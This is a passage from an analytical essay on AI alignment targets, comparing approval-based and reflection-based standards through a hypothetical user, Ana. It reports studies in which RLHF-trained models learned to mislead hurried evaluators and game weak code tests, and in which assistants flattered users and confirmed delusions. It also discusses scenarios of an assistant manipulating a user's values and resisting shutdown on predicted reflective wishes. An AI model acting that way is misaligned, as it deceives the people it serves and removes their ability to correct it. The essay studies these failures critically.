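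ParetoUD, one of their own proposals, is the most cautious of the eight. "UD" stands for unambiguously desirable. If EU_θ(π) is the expected total that policy π would get from a person in state θ, then π passes only if:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ that she could reach.

Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that no other passing policy could improve on for one version of Ana without being worse for another. In the two Decembers, the Ana who gives two thirds and the Ana who gives a fifth would both rather give a fifth than nothing, so a gift of a fifth could pass. But if a bad enough year could also produce an Ana who wants to keep every penny, she would block the gift, even if nobody expects her ever to exist. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing is often the only policy that passes.

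### Endorsement after the fact

It is tempting to wait and ask Ana later whether she is glad about what happened, since people often understand a decision better with hindsight. *Constructive Alignment*, by Kanwal and Tran, builds on this dynamic model and includes a limit of that kind. Let τ be the whole course of events, θ_T Ana's preferences at the end, and D how dissatisfied she is when she looks back. Then a policy is allowed only if:

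D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where ε is the amount of regret that the designer will tolerate. The paper calls this reflective endorsement, but it differs from the reflective standard in an important way. The judge is whoever Ana has become by time T, which depends partly on the assistant, whereas *r*(*s*₀) doesn't.

Suppose ε is 2, and the assistant gives away the whole inheritance in November. If it then leaves her alone, she spends the spring looking for somewhere to live with no money, and D is 9. If it instead spends the winter sending her true stories about people who live happily with almost nothing, by spring she thinks that wanting a secure home was vanity, and D is 1. In both cases she has lost the same money and her lease is ending, but only the second course passes, because D is below ε. The formula doesn't distinguish between an assistant that does something she will be glad of and one that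 makes her glad of what it has already done.

The timing of the question also matters. If T is midnight on the evening of the gift, both courses probably pass, because she hasn't had time to regret anything. The paper notes that its test depends on the time of evaluation, and suggests that a designer could require endorsement over a longer window. That would catch gifts she regrets in the spring, but it would also give the assistant more time to influence her.

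*Constructive Alignment* has a separate limit on influence, which the winter campaign would probably exceed. It compares Ana's expected preferences under the assistant's policy with those under a baseline policy, and caps both the total gap and the gap at any one moment. The cap limits how far the assistant can move her, whether or not the change is an improvement. If the assistant helped to arrange the two quiet years that reconciled her with her brother, their effect on her preferences would count toward the cap just as the effect of the stories about happy poverty would. Kanwal and Tran also admit that a baseline of no intervention isn't good enough where someone's existing path already reflects discrimination or addiction. On one view of her upbringing, Marta's path does, and a tight cap would keep her close to it.

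### The labels nobody has

The reflective standard seems to avoid the problem because the winter campaign can't change *r*(*s*₀), but a system has to learn *r*(*s*₀) from data, and nobody has ever observed it. The ideal training data would pair each decision with the verdict Ana would reach after good reflection. Designers can only collect the judgements of people as they are, such as Ana tonight, Ana next week with the pension forecast in front of her, or a stranger who gave away a fortune ten years ago.

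Observing more of what people do won't produce the missing labels. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner contains all her biases and mistakes as well as her good sense, and her behaviour is *p*(R). A system meant to help her has to infer R from her behaviour.

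Any R fits any behaviour, given a suitable *p*. Suppose the assistant knows exactly what Ana would do in every situation, including her small monthly donations to charity. Each row of this table predicts the same conduct.

| Explanation | What Ana wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | To help people and to have a secure home | Mostly sensibly, with some lapses |
| Indifferent | Nothing | By following fixed habits that have nothing to do with her wants |
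| Flawless | Exactly the things she does, because she does them | Perfectly |
| Perverse | The opposite of the things she does | By always picking what is worst by her own lights |

Scientists usually deal with this sort of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and they find that it favours the wrong explanations. The last three need little more than a description of the behaviour itself, while the ordinary one also has to specify how strong each of Ana's biases is and when it operates. Simplicity also doesn't separate the ordinary explanation from one in which she wants the reverse of everything and plans in reverse too, because the two programs are almost the same length. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system that picks a goal consistent with her behaviour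 can't rule out doing at least half as badly as the worst it could have done.

The proof that any R fits any behaviour takes only a couple of lines, but the other claims are less solid. The results about simplicity depend on a "reasonable" programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally for their conjecture that the ordinary explanation is more complicated than its rivals. They don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People often agree about each other's wants and mistakes, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. A designer could build in similar assumptions, for example that people who say they regret an angry decision usually do.

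The assistant could also ask Ana which of her choices were mistakes. Her answer would be useful, but it is one more piece of behaviour, and the assistant would still need an assumption about how far to trust it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about risky choices. Some participants changed their minds after the researchers argued for one of the answers. So people's views about what counts as a mistake are also open to persuasion.

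The two standards may be equivalent in practice. Suppose the designers give Ana a week, a pension forecast and a blunt friend, and then record her verdict on the gift. They might call that verdict a label for the reflective standard, but it is also the verdict of today's Ana after what is in effect a long message, which is what the persuasion standard requires. Someone who saw only the data couldn't tell which standard it was collected for.

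The standards still differ in how the system uses the data. Under the persuasion standard, Ana's verdict is the right answer, while under the reflective standard it is evidence that the system can discount. This is why the slanted question scored 9.4 points under the first standard and 5.4 under the second. The second assistant only needs to know that the slanted question sometimes misleads Ana, not that it does so 80% of the time, because any value of *q* above zero brings 7 − 2*q* below 7.

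But it does have to know which question is slanted, and it can't learn that from her answers. An assistant might assume that people say they want a flat because that is the respectable thing to want, and admit they'd hate owning one only when somebody mentions the worry. It would then conclude that the slanted question gets the honest answers. The same answers, half of them A after one wording and 90% A after the other, would fit this theory just as well.

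So the two standards differ only where designers can identify Ana's errors by something other than her approval. They can check when her lease ends even if she has forgotten, but they may have no such check on how much she owes to strangers. A system could learn from cases like the lease how tiredness and one-sided pitches affect people, and apply this to the gift if it assumes that the same influences distort moral judgements in the same way. Nobody can check that assumption directly, but it is more plausible than assuming that her judgement about the gift needs no correction.

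### What training on approval has produced

Researchers can measure the gap between approval and correctness in tasks with an answer key. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measures it for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the first model towards outputs the second scores highly.

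One task was to answer questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for the choice. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the answer key, while the 35 evaluators in the experiment had three minutes per question. The other task was to write programs, which ten students had ten minutes each to check. Nobody instructed the models to mislead anyone. The setup is a fair small-scale model of the two standards, where the untimed judgement represents reflection and the hurried approval represents Ana's yes at the end of the evening.

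| Task and training score | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general human preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

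Approval rose in all three cases, but the models' answers were hardly any more accurate. In the second row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The models had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence and to argue consistently for false answers. In the programming task, training rewarded code that passed two simple tests, much like those people write when checking code in a hurry. The models learned to write code that passed such tests but failed on harder inputs and was more difficult to read.

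Training made the bad outputs more likely to pass review, which is the mechanism behind the hidden fee in the third year. Wen and colleagues also tried a detection method that had been almost perfect at spotting a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. It did no better than chance on these models, so a detector for planted deception may miss deception that nobody intended.

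The models had about seven billion parameters each, which was small even in 2024, and the evaluators worked under tight time limits. They would surely have caught more errors with an hour per passage. The results show that this can happen under ordinary training methods, but they don't show how often it happens in current systems, whose developers no longer rely on human ratings alone.

More recent evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team looked for conversations that might disempower someone by distorting her beliefs about reality, replacing her value judgements with the AI's, or leading her to act against her own values. Another Claude model rated the conversations, and more than 95% of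 its ratings were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious potential to distort someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Ana's questions about her brother and her inheritance are much closer to the first group. Roughly one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and rates were higher among more vulnerable users.

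The assistant most often distorted beliefs through sycophancy, agreeing with users and flattering them instead of telling them the truth. In the worst cases, it confirmed that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking someone, or that someone was a prophet. Sharma and colleagues found that users usually asked for this confirmation and then built on it, so the assistant often didn't need to persuade them. Testing only whether Ana can be persuaded of something does not protect her when she arrives half convinced and the assistant agrees with her.

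The most worrying result for anyone who trains on approval is that users gave a thumbs-up more often than the baseline to conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment. This came from a separate set of conversations on which users had given feedback. A model trained to get more thumbs-up ratings would be learning from people who liked conversations that were riskier for them. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts ratings during training. Although its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, it sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher and didn't reliably discourage such replies.

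The researchers mention a more charitable explanation, which is that some people may really want to hand over decisions, as Ana did when she gave the assistant the house to deal with. The study mostly measured the potential for harm, because the researchers couldn't see what users valued or what they did next. Moderate and severe cases became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, but this may reflect a change in who gave feedback, or in how much people trust AI, rather than a change in the models.

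The researchers found some people who came back and said they regretted what had happened. Some had sent messages the assistant had written for them, and said afterwards "it wasn't me". Signs that someone had acted against her own values appeared in 0.018% of conversations, and signs that someone had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048%. The researchers think both figures are probably too low, because many people who regret something never return to say so. They detected no cases in which someone had ended up with value judgements that weren't her own. There may have been none, but regret is a poor way to detect them, because someone who has adopted the assistant's values will judge the result by those values and may not regret it.

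## Proposals that combine the two standards, and the view that rejects both

Neither Ana's approval tonight nor her later approval is a reliable guide on its own, so several proposals try to use one to check the other. They differ over whether the final decision should rest on her judgment in the kitchen or her judgment after she has thought it over.

### Explaining an action to a judge who has reflected

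Christiano's version came up in an online argument about corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. He wants an AI that serves the user's "short-term preferences-on-reflection". The phrase confused people, so Christiano explained that "short-term" means the preference is about the near future, and that the AI looks for a good next action instead of pursuing a distant goal for the user. "On reflection" means it is the preference the user would have after thinking, which the AI has to predict.

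Someone objected that such an AI would feed everyone sweets, because people like the taste and refuse sweets only because of the later effects. Christiano answered that people judge what happens soon partly by its later consequences. So Ana's short-term preference about her savings can already take account of her old age.

He added reflection because people can't always tell whether they are getting what they want. Ana may want to stay in control of her money and feel that she is, even though her fund's small print lets the assistant refuse withdrawals. An AI that aimed only to make her feel in control could leave her with no control.

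Wei Dai summarised what he took Christiano to mean. The AI takes an action that it could explain to a hypothetical human, who would then judge the action good, possibly with help from other AI systems. The way this human judges is itself the result of an imagined deliberation, which follows the real user's preferences about how to deliberate. If *h* is this judge, *d* passes when:

∃*m* E(*h* + *m*, *d*)

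The proposal takes the explanation from the persuasion standard, since *d* passes if some message persuades the judge, and takes the judge from the reflective standard. Using a reflective judge helps with the one-sided pitch, because a reflecting Ana would probably want to judge large gifts by hearing both sides, and *h* would then ask about the lease. But Christiano left open whether *h* must understand the assistant's reasons or only run a procedure, with AI help, that scores the action. If a score is enough, *h* could approve a plan that no human understands.

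The real Ana supplies the preferences about deliberation, but she doesn't hear the explanation and can't refuse. The participant who made the list asked about this. Christiano had said that we shouldn't expect the reflecting user to be happy with how correctable the AI is while the actual user is unhappy. He argued that an AI that understands people and is well calibrated should be right on average when it decides not to defer to someone. The participant replied that the two users would disagree about many things, since that is the point of reflection, so an AI that follows the reflecting user will probably upset the actual one.

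Christiano then said that "actual preferences" might be a better name for what he meant. Their important property is that he would rather have an AI that satisfies them than any other kind of AI. Reflection is the best way he knows to find these preferences, but a particular process of reflection could fail, for example if his reflecting self turned out to be selfish and opposed to his current values.

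This doesn't fully answer the participant. Ana may have most reason to want an AI that serves her actual preferences, but she could still be furious with it on the night it pays her brother. And people will take little comfort in the AI being right on average if it is wrong in their case.

Dai illustrated the point with the off switch. If the AI believes, correctly or not, that Ana would on reflection want it to keep running, it will resist when she tries to switch it off. It might have learned correctly that she wants to be able to stop it, but wrongly concluded that she would change her mind on reflection. Christiano agreed that whether his AI is corrigible depends on preferences-on-reflection. He added that designers may want to enforce corrigibility in every case, even where people wouldn't prefer it on reflection, to make the system more robust. Ana could then stop the AI from overruling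 her current wishes, which would guard against errors in its prediction of what she would want on reflection.

### Asking Ana, with safeguards

In Kosoy's proposal, dialogic reinforcement learning, the AI talks to the real user. The goal is for the AI, over the long run, to do about as well by the user's values as anyone could with the user's knowledge. That knowledge includes whatever she knows about her values, so the AI has to learn it by asking her.

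The AI writes its questions in a formal language, because they may concern complicated features of its model of the world. Ana couldn't read them, so each comes with an annotation in plain English. The AI has to convince her that the annotation is a fair translation. She can reject the annotation, or accept it and answer the question. Once they share some simple concepts, the AI can use them to explain harder ones.

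Questions can also manipulate, as the slanted one about the flat did. Kosoy therefore limits how hard the AI searches for the best question through quantilization, in which the AI picks at random from among the better questions instead of asking the one with the top score. Suppose one question in a million would seriously mislead Ana. An AI that always asks the highest-scoring question might ask that one. If it picks at random from the top 1%, the chance of asking a misleading question is at most one in 10,000, even if every misleading question is in the top 1%. The method relies on useful questions being much easier to find than harmful ones. To catch dishonest translations, Kosoy would add a form of debate, in which the AI also argues against its own annotation.

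The AI's model of the world includes **corruption**, meaning anything that manipulates the user or makes the information she gives unreliable. If the AI infers from this model that Ana's answers at ten at night are corrupted, it can discount them and ask at another time. As it learns more about corruption, it can better avoid harmful questions. It still needs some starting assumptions about what counts as corruption, because it can't identify corruption from Ana's answers alone.

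Outside the conversation, the AI starts with a baseline policy, such as doing nothing or copying what a human would do, and departs from it only as it learns what is safe. For Ana's savings, the baseline might be leaving them in the bank. Kosoy accepts that Ana may refuse to answer, change her mind or contradict herself. The AI favors her later answers over earlier ones, shows her any contradictions and asks her to resolve them.

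The AI asks for a **committed answer** only when it is about to do something irreversible. Ana can therefore talk about the gift all winter without triggering a transfer. When the decision can't wait any longer, the AI shows her the trade-offs, such as how many years of rent each size of gift would cost her, and asks her to decide. She can still change her mind after the transfer. The AI can't recover the money, but it should then do the best it can for her in her new situation.

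In a later version, Kosoy drops the separate commitment step and treats the user at each point in the possible course of events as a separate player with its own beliefs and values. The AI decides whether to wait based on what the present user believes about her future beliefs. If Ana thinks she is in no state to decide, the AI waits. If she thinks that grief has made her see clearly and that she will only get more confused, the AI has a reason to act now. The present Ana therefore has considerable say over how much reflection she gets, which suits her only if she is a good judge of her own state.

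This version also separates two ways Ana can change. She may be uncertain about her own values, and improving her beliefs about them is **legitimate**, while changing the values themselves is **illegitimate**. The AI has an incentive to encourage the first and avoid the second. If Ana already cares about her brother underneath the anger, reading her aunt's letters could help her see it. The winter of stories about happy poverty makes her want different things, so Kosoy's AI would avoid it.

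The distinction is attractive, but it only works if there is a fact about Ana's values apart from what she believes about them. Carlsmith's argument suggests that when her year at the charity leads her to give two thirds, there may be no fact about whether she has discovered how generous she is or become more generous. Kosoy has a partial reply. She admits that the order of ordinary questions may change the answers, but says that if a user's beliefs allow several equally plausible interpretations, learning any one of them should be good enough. That is reasonable if Ana would be content with any of them, but then a detail of the system's design may determine whether a charity gets a fifth of the money or two thirds.

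Kosoy also describes a serious weakness. The guarantee holds only if the AI can model the user's beliefs accurately. If those beliefs are too complicated for the AI to model, it could be capable of causing a catastrophe but unable to work out that it shouldn't.

She therefore adds a second requirement, which she calls low **dangerousness**. Choose some event *S*, such as Ana hiring a human adviser in the spring. Compare a policy that follows the baseline until *S* with one that follows the AI's learning algorithm until *S*. Both switch to the best available policy afterwards. Then:

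dangerousness = EU(baseline until *S*) − EU(learner until *S*)

where EU is expected utility by the user's lights. If the result is zero or less, running the AI has made things no worse. Including what happens after *S* matters because an AI could keep Ana happy all winter and still leave the adviser with nothing to work with.

Kosoy thinks this may be achievable even with a poor model of the user. The AI could draw questions at random from a fixed set, check that it predicts the answers, act only on what it has checked this way, and otherwise stay with the baseline. But Kosoy also objects to debate because no finite set of tests can rule out every rebuttal. If the system needs debate to keep its translations honest, this objection makes the requirement look infeasible.

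She also suggests a kind of off switch. The AI would shut down if it thought it likely enough that the user, at any uncorrupted point in the future, would say that all its assumptions were wrong. This lets a later, better informed Ana stop the AI today. Kosoy acknowledges that it doesn't help if Ana would only say the assumptions were wrong after the damage was done.

### Requiring a yes from both

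A simpler design aims at what Ana would endorse on reflection, but acts only where the assistant could also convince her now:

E(*r*(*s*₀), *d*) and ∃*m* ∈ M E(*s* + *m*, *d*)

| Decision | Ana on reflection | Ana now | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling the house | Yes | Yes, after a page of figures | Sells it |
| Giving everything away | No | Yes, after the photographs | Doesn't make the transfer |
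| Repaying her brother | Yes | No | Leaves him unpaid |
| Staking the lot on one spin of a roulette wheel | No | No | Doesn't place the bet |

Each test can catch errors that the other misses. In the earlier example with 1,000 plans, the assistant could convince Ana of 20 good plans and 49 bad ones, so 71% of the plans she could be convinced of were bad. Suppose the assistant's prediction of her reflected verdict also approves 5% of the bad plans. If the two tests make unrelated mistakes, only two or three bad plans pass both, and about 11% of the plans that pass are bad. If the same 49 bad plans pass both tests, the figure stays at 71%. The investment with a hidden fee in its third year would probably pass both, because a system that learned to predict reflection from people who miss such fees would miss them too.

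This extra safety disadvantages the brother, who gets nothing back while Ana is angry, even though his views play no part in either test. More generally, the assistant can't act on any improvement that Ana would have to live through before she could appreciate it. This mostly rules out Yudkowsky's medium and long distances, leaving the decisions on which the two standards already agreed.

The rule also exempts inaction from both tests. Without that exemption, the assistant could neither pay the brother nor leave him unpaid, because a reflecting Ana would object to leaving the debt unpaid about as strongly as today's Ana objects to paying it. The exemption does little harm to the brother if he can wait, but Ana's lease runs out in the spring, and each week of inaction leaves her less time to find somewhere to live.

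Small steps can recover some of the loss. The assistant can't repay the brother, but it could offer to fetch the aunt's letters from the house. Both Anas might agree to that, and reading the letters might change today's Ana's mind. Small steps have the same weakness here as under the veto reading. Checking them against *r*(*s*₀) helps only if the assistant checks both each step and where the steps are likely to lead.

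The conjunction is similar to ParetoUD, a rule from Carroll and colleagues that rules out any policy that some version of Ana thinks is worse than inaction. The conjunction gives only two versions of her a veto, so it should block fewer policies. *Constructive Alignment* argues that ParetoUD also needs an account of how to evaluate changes in preferences. The conjunction needs one too whenever a useful step would also change Ana.

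### Rules about how a person may be changed

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. She wants the food now, but on reflection she might endorse either request, depending on how the reflection is done. Another approach is to ask Alice how she wants the assistant to handle such conflicts, and how it is allowed to influence her preferences in the meantime.

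In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish what a person wants her preferences to be from how she wants them to form. A change that gives Alice exactly the preferences she hoped for can still be wrong if subliminal messages caused it. They also point out that the usual conditions for good reflection, such as full information and enough time, are themselves meta-preferences, and that some people feel their true preferences emerge when they are emotional. But a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. For example, Ana's faint wish that she cared less about having a garden is a poor reason to put her in a flat without one.

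A system can use people's preferences about their own preferences as a rule about consent. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) proposes that a recommender should ask users before showing them something that would change their preferences. Film ratings already do a little of this by warning people about a film's contents before they watch it. Asking also leaves room for changes that people welcome. For example, one author dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, since he feels he is missing out.

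Ana's assistant could tell her that the letters might soften her towards her brother, and ask whether she still wants to read them. This is a sensible way to combine the two standards. The assistant uses reflection to suggest how Ana's views might change, and Ana decides, with the views she has now, whether to let that happen. If she says no, her brother stays unpaid, but at least she was told about the letters and their possible effect before she refused.

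The assistant has to know what the letters will do to Alice before it can warn her, which is a demanding requirement. Ashton and Franklin also admit a loophole in which the system first changes a user's meta-preferences and then changes her other preferences with her consent. Alice's assistant might reassure her about her health until she no longer wants it to refuse anything. They cite work suggesting that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but say nobody knows how easy it would be to shift them.

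Alice's change of mind could also have innocent causes. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI should follow "legitimate" changes in moral preferences and perhaps ignore others, and that it can't tell them apart without knowing what caused the change. If Ana names a smaller gift after studying her pension forecast, the system should give her new answer more weight. If her answers just vary from day to day, it should use a method that tolerates noise. The two cases can look identical in a record of her answers, so the system needs to know about the forecast.

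*Constructive Alignment* goes further and turns meta-preferences into limits on the AI's policy. Besides its limits on regret and influence, it has one for conflict within the person. It divides preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and commitments to broad values. Let D_coh measure how strongly the layers disagree at time *t*. The total over time, with later conflict discounted by γ, must stay below a tolerance ε:

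Σₜ γᵗ D_coh(*t*) ≤ ε

This would discourage an assistant from feeding Ana's anger while she also believes in paying her debts. But she could reach the same low score by paying her brother or by ceasing to care about debts. Reading the letters would probably worsen the conflict for some weeks before easing it, so a tight limit could forbid the reading and allow her to stop caring. The limit therefore also requires some view of which of her values should give way.

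### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject the target that all these designs share. They argue that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences are useful evidence about those things but shouldn't be what an AI ultimately serves. They accept that reflection can help when someone is badly informed. But people also change through drift, deliberate remaking of themselves, or transformative experiences, and their later preferences needn't be better informed than their earlier ones, a description that fits the two Decembers well.

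They propose that an AI system should follow norms that suit its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those norms. For a general assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits what it doesn't know about a person's values. When a choice is hard, it helps her understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It lets her values develop without manipulating her, and it may refuse to help her harm others.

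Suppose people agreed that an assistant may not make a very large gift on someone's behalf within a month of a funeral, and must first tell the person if a gift would leave them homeless. Ana's assistant could follow both rules without predicting which December she would have. If she knew about the lease and still wanted to give everything away after the month had passed, it would presumably make the transfer. Ana might be appalled on reflection, but a good assistant isn't responsible for preventing every mistake. It also wouldn't secretly repay the brother, though it might decline to help her deny owing him anything.

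Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that developers already do something like this. The raters who help train chatbots usually judge whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they want it for themselves. This describes the task fairly, but changing the target doesn't make the raters more reliable. A hurried rater who can't spot a false answer will misjudge it whichever question they are asked.

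Their case for negotiated norms is largely practical. An AI can learn a limited set of rules more easily than everyone's preferences, and people can agree on rules without agreeing on how to rank all outcomes. Companies and governments with competing interests might accept such rules even if they would never build an AI that serves everyone impartially. Different systems can also have different norms. Self-driving cars, for example, follow the rules of the road.

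The obvious reply is that somebody still has to decide which norms are acceptable. Imagine that Marta's settlement negotiates rules for its AI assistant. The elders propose that it should discuss bank accounts only with husbands, and Marta sincerely agrees. If her actual agreement is enough, the norm passes for the same reasons that signing the form met the persuasion standard. If the test is what she would agree to under fair conditions, someone has to specify those conditions, much as they would specify *r*. For a norm *n* and every affected person *i*, the two tests are:

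∃*m* E(*s*ᵢ + *m*, *n*) or E(*r*(*s*ᵢ), *n*)

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues come close to the second test themselves. They suggest using norms that people would hypothetically agree on where no actual agreement exists. They also say that an AI's goals should be justifiable to each person on grounds that "none can reasonably reject", and "reasonably" has to exclude some of the rejections that people would actually make. They suggest giving copyright holders a veto over AI systems that copy their work, partly on the grounds that everyone would prefer this policy on reflection, once they understood its costs and benefits.

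The reply shows that the two standards come up again when people choose the norms, but it doesn't show that the norms are useless. A norm about gifts after funerals applies to thousands of people, most of whom aren't grieving when they discuss it, and critics can argue against it in public. If the norm was settled before Ana's aunt died, an assistant can't pick the wording most likely to persuade Ana at ten at night. Ana can't get her money back, but people can revise a norm after seeing how it works.

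Even with these norms, the assistant must decide which of Ana's statements express her values and which express her anger, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still require it to learn each user's preferences and respect the values behind them. A rule against manipulating her also needs a definition of manipulation. In Marta's settlement, the outcome depends heavily on whether the women can speak at the meeting where the elders propose the rule.
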